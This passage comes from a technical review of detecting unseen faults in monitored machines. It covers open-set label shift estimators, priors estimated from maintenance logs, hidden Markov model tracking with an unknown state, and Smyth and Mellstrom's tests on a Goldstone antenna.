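Suppose that $\pi$ is 5%, and that at some score $F_K$ is 98% and $F_m$ is 93.35%. The formula gives $F_U$ = (0.9335 − 0.95 × 0.98)/0.05 = 5%. A threshold at this score detects 95% of inputs from unseen classes, with a false alarm rate of 2%. If sampling error had raised the measured $F_m$ by a quarter of a percentage point, to 93.6%, the estimate of $F_U$ would have doubled to 10%.

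### How much data the method needs

Dividing by $\pi$ magnifies sampling errors. If the two measured curves are each off by at most $e$, the estimate of $F_U$ can be off by $e(2-\pi)/\pi$, which is $39e$ when 5% of the unlabelled data come from unseen classes and $199e$ when 1% do. The error in a measured curve shrinks only with the square root of the number of points. Liu and colleagues combine these facts into a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold detects at least a share $1-q-\varepsilon$ of inputs from unseen classes if each of the two sets has

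$$n > \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

independent points. The table gives the result for $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.05$, along with the time an antenna would need to record that many four-second windows.

| Share from unseen classes | Points in each set | Recording time for each set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 320,000 | 15 days |
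| 5% | 1.33 million | 2 months |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 4.4 years |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 440 years |

These times are optimistic because the theorem assumes independent points, and consecutive windows from one machine are far from independent.

The guarantee holds for any detector, but a bad one causes many false alarms. A detector that scored inputs at random would have to flag about 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of those from unseen classes.

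In practice the method needs much less data than the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with nine features, three or four of which shifted by three standard deviations in the novel inputs. Their detector was an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. They aimed to detect 98% of the novel inputs. With 10,000 points in each set, they detected 97.5% on average when the novel share was 10%, and 93.2% when it was 1%. In the 1% case, 95 of the 100 runs reached a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with 6.4 million points. With only 100 points, about one of which was novel, they detected 71% on average.

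The estimated $F_U$ is the difference between two noisy curves, so it can fall where it should rise, or go below zero. Forcing it to rise steadily from 0 to 1 worked poorly. In the 1% case with 10,000 points, this raised detection to 98.4% but also raised the false alarm rate from 6.5% to 52%.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*. When the unseen share is small, a fixed total number of points is best split about evenly between the clean and unlabelled sets. On six standard tabular datasets with a target detection rate of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending mainly on how well the detector separated the classes. A monitor with a guaranteed detection rate can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

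### Overestimating the share

A team that does not know $\pi$ can use an upper bound, $\pi'$. The formula then returns a blend of the two curves:

$$F'_U(s) = \frac{\pi'-\pi}{\pi'}\,F_K(s) + \frac{\pi}{\pi'}\,F_U(s)$$

Known classes normally get lower novelty scores than unseen ones, so the blend makes the unseen classes look less novel than they are. The threshold is therefore too low, which preserves the detection guarantee but causes extra false alarms.

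Overestimating the share can cause a very high false alarm rate. Suppose the true share is 5%, the team assumes 6%, and there are unlimited data. The blend is then one-sixth $F_K$, so keeping it below 5% requires $F_K$ to be below 30%. The monitor therefore flags at least 70% of all known-class windows, even if the detector separates the classes perfectly. In their 2022 tests, Liu and colleagues overestimated the share by up to one percentage point, with true shares of 10% to 40%. Detection rose by at most 4.7 percentage points, but the false alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 points.

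Collecting more data cannot help detect the mistake, because the blend is a valid distribution and, together with $\pi'$, reproduces the unlabelled data exactly. In the extreme case, $\pi' = 1$, every unlabelled window would come from an unseen class that mostly looks normal. Without further assumptions, unlabelled data can therefore provide only a lower bound on the share, but the guarantee requires an upper bound.

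One common response is to estimate the smallest share that fits. If $p_m(x)$ is the density of the unlabelled data, the known classes can account for at most

$$\min_x \frac{p_m(x)}{p(x \mid K)}$$

of it, and the rest must come from unseen classes. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators based on this idea and found that several gave reasonable results.

The smallest share equals the true share if some inputs occur in known classes but never in unseen ones. A uniform unseen-class density violates this condition only slightly. In the earlier three-feature example, the normal density peaks at 1,270 and the uniform density is 0.25, so this method would underestimate the share by 0.02% of its value. An intermittent fault causes a much larger error. If 30% of its windows look exactly like normal ones, the estimate is only 70% of the true share.

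### Open-set label shift

With several known classes, their frequencies may also change between training and use. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) studied this problem in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, assuming that a new class can appear and the frequencies of the known classes can change, but that each known class keeps the same distribution of inputs. Saerens and colleagues' procedure did not allow for a new class.

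The unseen share can be ambiguous even with unlimited data. In an example from the paper, there are two known classes and five possible readings. The last two columns describe different unseen classes, either of which could explain the unlabelled data.

| Reading | Known class A | Known class B | Unlabelled data | Unseen class with a 40% share | Unseen class with a 31% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
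| 1 | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 6.75% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.65% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 76.25% | 98.4% |

If the unseen class has a 40% share, A and B have 30% each. If it has 31%, A has 19% and B has 50%. Both explanations reproduce the unlabelled column. (The paper prints 6.45% instead of 0.65% for reading 3, a slip that would make its column add up to more than 100%.)

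Each unseen class in the table never produces two of the readings that the known classes produce. Someone who knew which two could work out the shares of A and B from those readings alone. Garg and colleagues prove that such a set of readings normally has to exist, but the example shows that its existence is not enough, because one cannot tell from the data which readings belong to it.

They give two stronger conditions, either of which is sufficient. Under strong positivity, each known class produces some readings that no other class, known or unseen, produces. The share of class $j$ is then the minimum of $p_m(x)/p(x \mid j)$ over $x$, because the ratio equals the share at those readings and other classes can only raise it elsewhere. Under separability, the unseen class never produces a reading that a known class could produce, and the known classes' profiles differ enough that their shares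 can be worked out.

PULSE relies on strong positivity. Separate estimates of the known classes' shares tend to be too high, and with many classes the errors add up, so subtracting the total from one leaves little for the unseen class. PULSE therefore uses these estimates only for the known classes' relative shares. It reweights the training data to match them, then trains a second network to separate these data from the unlabelled data. During training, it repeatedly estimates the unseen class's share and discards the unlabelled examples that look most like known ones.

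The final classifier has the same form as Smyth's. It multiplies the class model's outputs, corrected for the new class frequencies, by $p(K \mid x)$, which the second network supplies. Here, though, the unlabelled data provide both the prior and the evidence about what the unseen class looks like.

On seven datasets of images, text and biological measurements, PULSE's average error in estimating the unseen share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Estimates this accurate are useful when the true share is between 22% and 64%, but for a fault that occupies 0.1% of windows, even the smallest of these errors is eight times the true share.

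### Allowing the classes to overlap

Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so they satisfy neither of the sufficient conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, replace these conditions with an assumption about how the classes are related. They take one known class, with density $f_0$, as a baseline and require every other class, including the unseen one, to have a density of the form

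$$f_k(x) = f_0(x)\,e^{\alpha_k + \beta_k^\top \phi(x)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of features that the designer chooses, often just $x$, and $f_0$ can have any shape. The two tachometer classes fit this form because the noisy tachometer's density is the normal one multiplied by $e^{2x-4}$. The assumption removes the ambiguity because a blend of a known class and the unseen class generally does not fit the form.

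The method fits all the shares and densities together and gives confidence intervals for the shares. In simulations with three known classes and an unseen share of 40%, the typical error in that share was 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for PULSE, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In a test on mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the unseen class, the method estimated the unseen share at 41.4%, close to the true 40%. PULSE's estimate of 38.8% was also close, but PULSE estimated one known class's share at 37% when the true share was 20%.

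The simulated data satisfied the model's assumption exactly. A real "unknown" state may not, even if each individual fault does, because a mixture of many faults generally has a different form from a single fault. The theory also assumes that the unseen class's share of the data is not negligible.

### When the known classes change too

If machines run at high load more often in service than they did in training, high-load windows become more common in the unlabelled data, and a method that assumes fixed known classes can mistake the increase for a new class. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that strong positivity is not enough in this situation. For any algorithm, there are cases that satisfy this condition in which the algorithm does no better than chance.

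They assume instead that unseen classes never produce an input that known classes could produce, and that every known-class input in service was also possible in training. The second assumption still holds if the mix of familiar loads changes, but it fails if a load appears that was absent from training.

CoLOR looks for a detector that flags as much of the unlabelled data as possible while flagging no more than 1% of the training data. If high-load windows are more common in the unlabelled data, flagging them does not help, because that would also flag many training windows. A network trained only to separate the training data from the unlabelled data has no such limit and can learn the change in load instead of the fault.

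Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on photographs of scenes. In each test, the known classes were indoor scenes and the novel class was one kind of outdoor scene, which made up about 7% of the unlabelled data. The table gives the AUROC with and without a change in the mix of indoor scenes.

| Method | Known classes changed | Known classes unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoLOR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Separating training from unlabelled data | 0.91 | 1.00 |
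| PULSE | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ARPL (uses no unlabelled data) | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where CoLOR scored 0.77 and ARPL 0.76. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that existing methods performed worse as the share of novel examples decreased.

### Unlabelled data without any unseen faults

A share of 7% is still very high for machine faults, and an unlabelled recording may contain no unseen fault. The antenna in the earlier example, which has 2,000 rare ways to fail, has a 55% chance of no failure in three months.

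The mixture formula fails badly if the true share is zero and the team assumes 1%. It then returns $F_K$ itself as the score distribution of the unseen classes, so a team aiming for 95% detection would set a threshold that flags 95% of ordinary windows.

A recording that contains an unseen fault helps less than its size suggests, because the 900 windows filled by an hour-long fault all show the same fault. Liu and colleagues assume that future inputs from unseen classes come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. But if the 2,000 faults are equally likely, the next one has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the same kind, so a threshold tuned to the recorded fault may miss the next one. Pooling recordings from many machines helps because it adds separate faults, which a longer recording of one fault does not.

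These methods therefore suit unseen classes that appear regularly, such as a new defect on a production line. For rare faults, a simple threshold set on normal data is safer, and the prior has to come from another source.

### Counting kinds of failure

Engineers can estimate the prior from maintenance logs, without any sensor data. If they chose the known classes themselves, as on the antennas, they only have to count the logged failures outside those classes. If 18 of the last 40 failures were of other kinds, the chance that the next one will be too is about 45%.

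This count fails if the training data come from the same log, because every logged failure then belongs to a known class and the count is zero. The Good–Turing estimator, which statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next animal caught will be a new species, handles this case. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, by the number of observations, $n$:

$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

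To see why, we can remove each failure from the log in turn and count it as new if no others of its kind remain. This happens when its kind appeared only once. If six kinds appear once among 40 failures, six of the 40 removals give a new kind, so the estimate is 15%.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) connects this estimator to conformal prediction, which gives a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A list restricted to known labels cannot reach 90% if 15% of cases have a new label. The paper's method tests whether a case could have a new label and, if necessary, adds a "joker" to the list to represent every unseen label.

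Both the estimator and the guarantee assume exchangeability, meaning that the observations are equally probable in any order. Failures of an ageing machine violate this assumption because worn parts fail in ways that new parts do not. Faults that engineers introduce on purpose violate it too. Counting windows instead of failures reduces the estimate to nearly zero, because every fault that lasts more than four seconds then appears several times. The estimate is also sensitive to diagnosis when the log is small. If two of the six one-off failures turn out to be the same fault, $N_1$ falls to four and the estimate to 10%.

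Good–Turing estimates the chance that a failure is of a new kind, but the prior in Bayes' rule should be the share of windows that come from unseen classes. Suppose a machine fails once a month, 15% of failures are of a new kind, and each failure lasts an hour before repair. Unseen faults then occupy an average of 0.15 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, or 0.02% of windows, so the prior odds are about 1 to 4,900. With these odds, the window with a density ratio of 25 has a 0.5% chance of coming from an unseen class. The window with a ratio of 5,000 has a 51% chance, compared with 99% under the earlier prior of 2%.

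## Tracking known and unknown states over time

The hybrid model classifies each four-second window separately. But a machine that was normal four seconds ago is almost certainly still normal, and a machine with a fault usually still has it. Smyth and Mellstrom point out in *Low False-Alarm Fault Monitoring with Markov Models* that noisy features make a classifier's output fluctuate even when the machine's condition stays the same.

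Smyth used a hidden Markov model, which combines the evidence from successive windows according to its strength. A rule that waits for several alarms in a row would treat a slightly suspicious window the same as one with overwhelming evidence.

### The forward recursion

A hidden Markov model describes a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and may change state between windows. The next state depends only on the current one. The states are hidden, but each window's features depend on the current state. For the antennas, the states were normal operation, the known faults and the unknown state.

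Let $a_{ji}$ be the transition probability from state $j$ to state $i$, and let $x_{1:t}$ stand for the features of windows 1 to $t$. The aim is to find the probability of each state given all the windows so far. It is easier to work first with the joint quantity

$$\alpha_i(t) = p(\text{state } i \text{ at } t,\; x_{1:t})$$

The machine must have been in some state $j$ one window earlier, so summing over the possibilities gives

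$$\alpha_i(t) = \sum_j p(x_t \mid i \text{ at } t,\; j \text{ at } t-1,\; x_{1:t-1})\; p(i \text{ at } t \mid j \text{ at } t-1,\; x_{1:t-1})\; \alpha_j(t-1)$$

Two assumptions simplify this. The current features depend only on the current state, so the first factor becomes $p(x_t \mid i)$. The current state depends only on the previous state, so the second becomes $a_{ji}$. The result is the forward recursion:

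$$\alpha_i(t) = p(x_t \mid i) \sum_j a_{ji}\, \alpha_j(t-1), \qquad p(i \text{ at } t \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\alpha_i(t)}{\sum_k \alpha_k(t)}$$

The sum predicts the state before the new window arrives, and the factor in front corrects the prediction using the new features. This is Bayes' rule again, except that the prior now comes from the previous window. The software needs to store only one number per state.

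### Turning posteriors into likelihoods

The recursion needs $p(x_t \mid i)$, the likelihood of the features in each state, but the hybrid model outputs $p(i \mid x_t)$. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_t \mid i) = \frac{p(i \mid x_t)\; p(x_t)}{p(i)}$$

The factor $p(x_t)$ is the same for every state, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The software can therefore divide each posterior by the prior used to compute it, as Smyth does in the patent.

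Without this division, the prior would count again in every window. With a prior of 2% for the unknown state, each window would multiply the odds against it by 49, so even features that were 25 times more probable under an unseen class would lower the probability of the unknown state.

Smyth called the integration with the hybrid model straightforward and did not derive it. Dividing the two hybrid equations by their priors, $\pi$ for the unknown state and $(1-\pi)\,p(i \mid K)$ for known class $i$, and dropping the shared factor leaves

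$$\text{unknown: } p(x \mid U), \qquad \text{known class } i\text{: } \frac{p(i \mid x, K)}{p(i \mid K)}\; p(x \mid K)$$

The transition probabilities replace the prior $\pi$. If the class model and the known-class density come from the same mix of training data, the second expression is the density of class $i$. The mix then no longer matters, and the earlier correction for class frequencies in service is unnecessary.

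Suppose a class model trained on equal numbers of examples from four known classes gives fault A a probability of 0.90 for a window, and the window's density is 0.002 under the known classes and 0.05 under the unseen class. The likelihood of fault A is 0.90/0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0072, so the window is about 7 times as likely under the unknown state as under fault A.

A hidden Markov model with only known classes can mask an unseen one, because its smoothing removes the fluctuations that might have warned an operator. In *Online Degradation Assessment and Adaptive Fault Detection Using Modified Hidden Markov Model*, Lee, Li and Ni simulated a machine with four known states and a fifth that the model lacked. When the fifth state's readings lay between those of the known states, the model's probabilities fluctuated visibly. When the readings lay far outside the known states' range, the model assigned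 a probability of 99.7% to one of the known states.

### Transition probabilities from failure records

Speech recognition systems learn transition probabilities from long recordings. A fault monitor has no comparable recordings, because engineers decide when staged faults start and stop. Smyth instead calculates the probabilities from reliability data. If a window lasts $T$ and the mean time between failures is MTBF, the chance of leaving the normal state in one window is

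$$1 - a_{\text{normal, normal}} = \frac{T}{\text{MTBF}}$$

The designer divides this chance among the faults according to how often each occurs.

A state's self-transition probability, $a$, determines how long it lasts. The state lasts exactly $n$ windows if it continues $n-1$ times and then ends, which has probability $a^{n-1}(1-a)$. This is a geometric distribution with a mean of

$$\text{expected duration} = \frac{1}{1-a} \text{ windows}$$

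The table shows these calculations for the settings in Smyth's 1993 paper.

| Event | Assumed average | Probability per 4-second window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unknown fault starts | Every 20 minutes | 1/300 |
| An unknown fault continues | Lasts 10 seconds | 0.6 |
| A particular known fault starts | Every hour | 1/900 |
| A known fault continues | Lasts 1 hour | 0.9989 |

Smyth chose 10 seconds with brief disturbances in mind. If normal and unknown are the only states, the machine under these settings spends 10 of every 1,210 seconds, or 0.8% of the time, in the unknown state. The transition probabilities therefore still imply a prior for the unknown state.

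The mean time between failures depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The antenna's trouble reports implied about 30 hours for faults that needed repair, but including intermittent faults reduced the figure to about one hour. A fault that needs repair has no natural duration, because it lasts until somebody shuts the machine down. Smyth suggests adding a "halt" state as the only state the model can move to from such a fault.

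### Two windows of evidence

To see how the recursion accumulates evidence, suppose that normal and unknown are the only states, the machine is certainly normal at the start, and two windows in a row have features 100 times more probable in the unknown state than in the normal state.

Before the first window, the predicted probability of the unknown state is 1/300. The evidence raises its odds from 1/299 to 100/299, which is a probability of 25%.

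For the second window, the unknown state can either continue or start afresh, so its predicted probability is

$$0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times \frac{1}{300} \approx 0.153$$

The odds are then 100 × 0.153/0.847, or about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. The table shows that a single-window glitch gives a very different result. Its last row applies Bayes' rule to each window separately, using the long-run share of 0.8% as the prior.

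| Case | Unknown after window 1 | Unknown after window 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both windows favour "unknown" | 25% | 95% |
| Window 1 favours "unknown", window 2 favours "normal" by 100 to 1 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Both favour "unknown", judged separately | 45% | 45% |

Later windows can also improve earlier estimates. Once the second window confirms the first, the probability that the machine was already in the unknown state during window 1 rises from 25% to 94%. Smyth's software revised each estimate using the next five windows, which delayed the revised estimate by 20 seconds. Using more than five windows made no difference.

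Errors in the failure rate have a limited effect because the recursion applies the rate only once, when the fault starts. A tenfold error changes the evidence by a single factor of ten, which clear windows soon outweigh. When Smyth made the chance of leaving the normal state ten times smaller, the delay in detecting known faults grew from one window to two or three. Making it ten times larger left the estimates slightly less stable but caused no extra false alarms.

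### When a slow fault looks like a series of glitches

The self-transition probability matters more for a long fault because the recursion applies it in every window. A value of 0.6 implies that 40% of unknown faults end after one window and fewer than one in a thousand last a minute. If an unseen fault persists and changes the features only slightly, the model keeps predicting that the fault is about to end.

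The next table shows where the probability of the unknown state settles if every window favours it over the normal state by the same ratio. The last column uses a mean duration of 400 seconds, as Smyth's patent does for known faults.

| Evidence per window | Assumed mean duration 10 seconds | Assumed mean duration 400 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 1 | 4% | 98% |
| 2 to 1 | 35% | 99% |
| 3 to 1 | 67% | 99.5% |
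| 10 to 1 | 93% | 99.9% |

If each window favours a lasting fault by 1.5 to 1, a minute of windows favours it by more than 400 to 1. Yet the model with the 10-second setting gives the unknown state a probability of only 4%, however long the fault continues. In each window, the model cuts the accumulated odds by 40%, which more than cancels the 50% increase from the new evidence.

A slow unseen fault can also be labeled as a known one. Under the 1993 settings, a known fault continues with probability 0.9989, so during a long fault the unseen-class density must be at least about 1.7 times the known fault's density in a typical window for the unknown state to become more probable.

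Lengthening the assumed duration for all unknown faults would make the model slower to recognise that a brief disturbance has ended. Smyth and Mellstrom suggested dividing the unknown state into intermittent, transient and permanent versions. These can share one unseen-class density and differ only in their transition probabilities. For example, suppose the designer adds a second unknown state that starts once in 30 hours on average and lasts 400 seconds. If each window's data are 1.5 times as likely under the unknown states as under the known ones, the combined probability of the two unknown states passes 50% after 24 windows, or about a minute and a half.

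Even with several versions, each duration still has a geometric distribution, so the most probable length is one window. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2012) describes models that allow any distribution of durations. This suits a fault with a typical length, such as a valve that sticks for about five seconds, but the designer has to know that length or have data to learn it from.

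### Dependent windows and simultaneous faults

The recursion also assumes that, within a given state, the noise in each window is independent of the noise in the previous one. Smyth and Mellstrom consider this reasonable if windows do not overlap and are much longer than the machine's response times. A slow outside influence can still break this assumption. For example, one gust of wind might disturb three successive windows, each of which then favours the unknown state by 10 to 1. The first window raises the probability of that state to 3%, and the recursion raises it to 57% by the third, even though the last two windows mostly repeat the evidence of the first.

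Quinn and Williams (2007), in *Known Unknowns*, model this dependence directly. They monitored premature babies in intensive care, using heart rate, blood pressure and other readings taken every second. Their model, a switching Kalman filter, predicts how the readings should change in each condition, so its assessment of a new reading depends partly on the ones before it.

Quinn and Williams's counterpart to the unknown state is the "X-factor", which copies the normal dynamics but multiplies the variance of the random changes by $\xi$. With $\xi = 2$, a single Gaussian reading 1.2 standard deviations from the mean is already more likely under the X-factor than under the normal model. One such reading is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over a long run of them. They tested the model on nine babies. It detected the unusual periods marked by clinicians with an AUROC of 0.81, and adding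 the X-factor changed the AUROC for the four known patterns by no more than 0.02.

*Factorial Switching Linear Dynamical Systems applied to Physiological Condition Monitoring*, by Quinn, Williams and McIntosh, also allows several conditions to be present at once. For example, a blood sample can disturb the pressure reading while the baby's heart slows for an unrelated reason. Each condition switches on and off separately, and the paper specifies which condition determines each reading when several overlap. The X-factor explains only readings that no known abnormal condition accounts for.

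This flexibility requires a lot of computation, because ten conditions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and a full update considers about a million transitions between them. Quinn and colleagues reduced the work by allowing only one condition to change per second. If a machine had both a long-lasting known fault and a new transient, Smyth's simpler model would have to label it as one or the other.

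### Models that add new states

A model with a single unknown state cannot distinguish one unseen fault from another. Smyth's long-term goal was to find distinct groups among the windows labelled "unknown" and add each to the model as a new state. Smyth warned that this might be impossible for continuous features without strong assumptions about how the data arise.

The method by Lee and colleagues, published in 2010, adds states while the machine runs. After choosing the most probable known state, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new readings to that state's mean. If the distance exceeds a set limit for $R$ consecutive samples, the method creates a new state. A larger $R$ prevents more false detections but delays the response. In a test on a lathe whose coolant the team shut off partway through, the method labelled 99.1% of samples correctly, compared with 77.7% for an ordinary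 hidden Markov model. The ordinary model had no label for cutting without coolant, so it could only mislabel the samples from that period.

Infinite hidden Markov models make the creation of states part of the probability calculation. If the machine has moved from state $j$ to state $k$ on $n_{jk}$ occasions, out of $n_j$ moves from $j$ in total, the probability of the next such move is

$$\frac{n_{jk} + \alpha\, \beta_k}{n_j + \alpha}$$

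Here $\alpha$ is a constant (unrelated to the $\alpha_i(t)$ above), and the weights $\beta_k$ sum to one, with some weight reserved for a state that has not yet occurred. With $\alpha = 1$ and a reserved weight of 0.1, the chance of a new state after 10,000 normal windows is about 1 in 100,000. The longer the system runs normally, the more evidence the model needs to infer a new state.

These models tend to create too many states, as *An Adaptive Online HDP-HMM for Segmentation and Classification of Sequential Data* (2015) notes. A common remedy, from *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (2009), is to give extra prior weight to staying in the same state.

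Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, show why a single extreme reading can still create a false state. A new state starts with a broad distribution, much like an unseen-class density. The further a reading lies from all existing states, the more probable the new state becomes relative to them. They prove that reducing the influence of outliers on each state's parameters does not solve this. Their method therefore also pools several readings before it allows a change of state, which delays the detection of real changes. It cut forecasting errors by up to 67% compared with other online Bayesian methods, on data that included electricity demand and financial markets. They did not test it on machine faults.

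*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) tests each modelled fault against the measurements and declares the fault unmodelled if every candidate is rejected. This requires neither an explicit unknown state nor a density for unseen classes, but each test has a chance of rejecting the true fault, which the designer might cap at 5%. An unmodelled fault that behaves almost exactly like a modelled one still gets the modelled fault's label.

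## Tests on spacecraft antennas and industrial machines

Smyth and Mellstrom tested their monitors in the early 1990s on a 34-metre research antenna at Goldstone, California. Each test lasted about an hour or less, and the engineers staged nearly all of the faults. Recent studies of unseen faults use more data, mostly from simulations and test rigs.

### An hour without false alarms

The first field test, in November 1991, involved only known faults. In *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems*, Smyth and Mellstrom trained a neural network on 450 windows from early that year and ran it on 596 new windows at the antenna. Used alone, the network misclassified five windows (0.84%), all of them false alarms. When a hidden Markov model combined the evidence over time, there were no errors.

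A classifier that fitted a Gaussian to each condition, tested for comparison with the network, misclassified 17% of the windows on its own and 14% with the hidden Markov model, which smooths the classifications over time. For one fault, compensation loss (a short circuit in an amplifier), smoothing raised the Gaussian classifier's error rate from 34% to 43%, according to Smyth's patent. Smoothing reinforces an error that persists from window to window.

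A short paper by Smyth and Mellstrom describes blind tests that appear to cover the same hour. The monitor identified all three hardware failures that they introduced, with no false alarms in just over an hour. (The patent lists only two faults.)

This is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

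$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

For one hour, the bound is about three false alarms an hour. But a false alarm can only happen while the antenna is normal, which was for roughly 30 minutes according to the patent, so the bound rises to about six an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one a day would take three days of monitoring a normal antenna without a false alarm.

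The comparison with the Gaussian system is also inconclusive. The short paper reports three false alarms for that system, and the patent reports one. Even if three is correct, two equally good systems would have a 1 in 8 chance of this result, with all three alarms coming from the Gaussian system, assuming the alarms were independent.

The scoring also assumed that the antenna was normal whenever nobody had introduced a fault. About 460 seconds into the test, a large glitch made the network favour a tachometer failure, and the hidden Markov model smoothed this away. Smyth counted the network's response as an error, although the sensor readings had changed and this monitor had no unknown state to assign the glitch to.

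### One known fault and three unseen ones

In the 1991 test where the network mistook a left-out condition for normal, Smyth and Mellstrom compared the network with a density model that used five Gaussians for each of the other three conditions. Normal was also the closest match under this model, but the density was far below its usual range for normal training data, so a threshold on the density could have flagged the condition.

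Smyth and Mellstrom warned that a density model nearly always fits its training data better than new data from the same class. A threshold set on training data will therefore tend to cause more false alarms than intended.

In their February 1993 report, Smyth and Mellstrom tested a monitor that included an "unknown" state. They used recordings from two days, each about 30 minutes long and divided into six stages of roughly five minutes.

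| Minutes | Condition of the antenna | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | Normal | Normal |
| 5–10 | Failed tachometer | Unknown |
| 10–15 | Compensation loss | Known fault |
| 15–20 | Normal | Normal |
| 20–25 | Noisy tachometer | Unknown |
| 25–30 | Encoder failure, intermittent | Unknown |

One Gaussian modelled the normal data and another modelled the data from compensation loss, both using the three features of the motor current. The unknown state had a uniform density, and there was no class model. The Gaussians were trained on one day's recording and tested on the other's, and then the two days were swapped.

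The monitor recognised compensation loss and assigned the other three faults to the unknown state. Smyth and Mellstrom show this with plots of the probabilities but give no detection rates. The encoder failure is the most valuable case because it was a real fault that staff later repaired. However, earlier work on the same antenna had already shown that these features helped detect abnormal events. The faults were missing from the training data, but the designers knew about them.

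During the first five minutes of one recording, the probability of normal operation dropped at least twice, although nobody had introduced a fault. Smyth and Mellstrom rechecked the sensor data and concluded that the drops were probably not false alarms. The antenna seemed to have been in a transient state that nobody noticed at the time.

Checking only the alarms favours the monitor. It raises an alarm when the features are unusual, so an engineer who examines the signal at that moment will often find something odd, even if the antenna has no fault. Smyth and Mellstrom do not describe a search for transients that the monitor missed. It would be fairer for someone to mark the transients before seeing when the alarms occurred.

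### The hybrid model on the antenna

Smyth published a test of the full hybrid model later in 1993. The class model was a network with twelve input features and eight hidden units. Its classes were the normal condition and three faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and compensation loss. The density model was a mixture of ten Gaussians on two of the twelve features, and the unknown state had a uniform density. A hidden Markov model with five states combined the evidence over time. The software ran in real time on a Macintosh II at the antenna, with models trained on data from some months earlier.

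During an hour-long run, Smyth introduced a tachometer fault after 15 minutes and compensation loss after 45, each for 15 minutes. The network alone gave a noisy estimate of the probability of normal operation, with many potential false alarms. The hybrid's estimate was much steadier, but Smyth attributes this to the hidden Markov model, which the network alone did not have. We can therefore learn little about the density model from the plotted comparison.

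A single event between the eighth and tenth minutes provides better evidence. The hybrid assigned the antenna to the unknown state, and Smyth later found large transients of unknown origin in the sensor data. Without the density model, the monitor also detected a problem, but it labelled the transient as one of the known faults. This happened both with and without the hidden Markov model, so the different result here came from the density model. A repair crew relying on the class model would have looked for a fault that the antenna did not have.

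The timetable is almost identical to that of the 1991 field test, and the transient comes at about the same point as the glitch at 460 seconds. The two tests may have used the same recording, although they used different networks. If so, the 1991 monitor got a perfect score despite labelling a real transient as normal.

Smyth also tried the density model alone. It detected unknown states about as well as the hybrid, as the equations predict, but was significantly worse at telling the known faults apart. Smyth gives no figures and does not say how many features this version used. If it used only two, while the network used twelve, the comparison was uneven.

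The 1991 results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the density model. The Gaussian classifier that misclassified 17% of the windows treated the twelve features as independent within each condition, because each condition had only about 150 training examples. In the test with one condition left out, the model with five Gaussians per condition separated the remaining three about as well as the network did.

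In further tests, Smyth removed known faults from the network's training data and presented them to the hybrid, which detected the unknown state "in all cases". Smyth does not say how many cases there were, how quickly the hybrid responded or how often it raised false alarms. The removed faults may still have influenced the design, since Smyth chose the density model's two features for their sensitivity to changes in the system.

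### Plans to put the monitor into service

In *Markov monitoring with unknown states*, Smyth (1994) also tested the extended method on data from one of the network's antennas. Smyth concluded that the method was practical and could both distinguish known conditions and detect previously unknown faults.

By then, the laboratory was preparing to use the monitor in routine operation. According to the presentation *Hidden Markov models and neural networks for fault detection in dynamic systems*, the monitor would be in use on DSS-24, a new 34-metre antenna, by July 1994. In his 1993 paper, Smyth expected the first such antenna to be delivered in late 1994, followed by similar ones in Spain and Australia in 1995 and 1996.

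The monitor was to warn operators in real time and select unusual data to record, so that engineers could later compare them with other events, such as a receiver losing its lock on a signal. A year of such records would have been far better evidence than the one-hour tests, but these publications describe only plans and give no results from routine operation.

### Chemical plants with several operating modes

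Recent studies of open-set fault diagnosis usually replace the density for unseen classes with a threshold on a distance. Li and colleagues developed one such method in 2025 for plants that switch between operating modes, for example to change their mix of products. The same fault can form a separate cluster of features in each mode. A single centre for the class may lie in the gap between these clusters, where an unseen fault could also fall.

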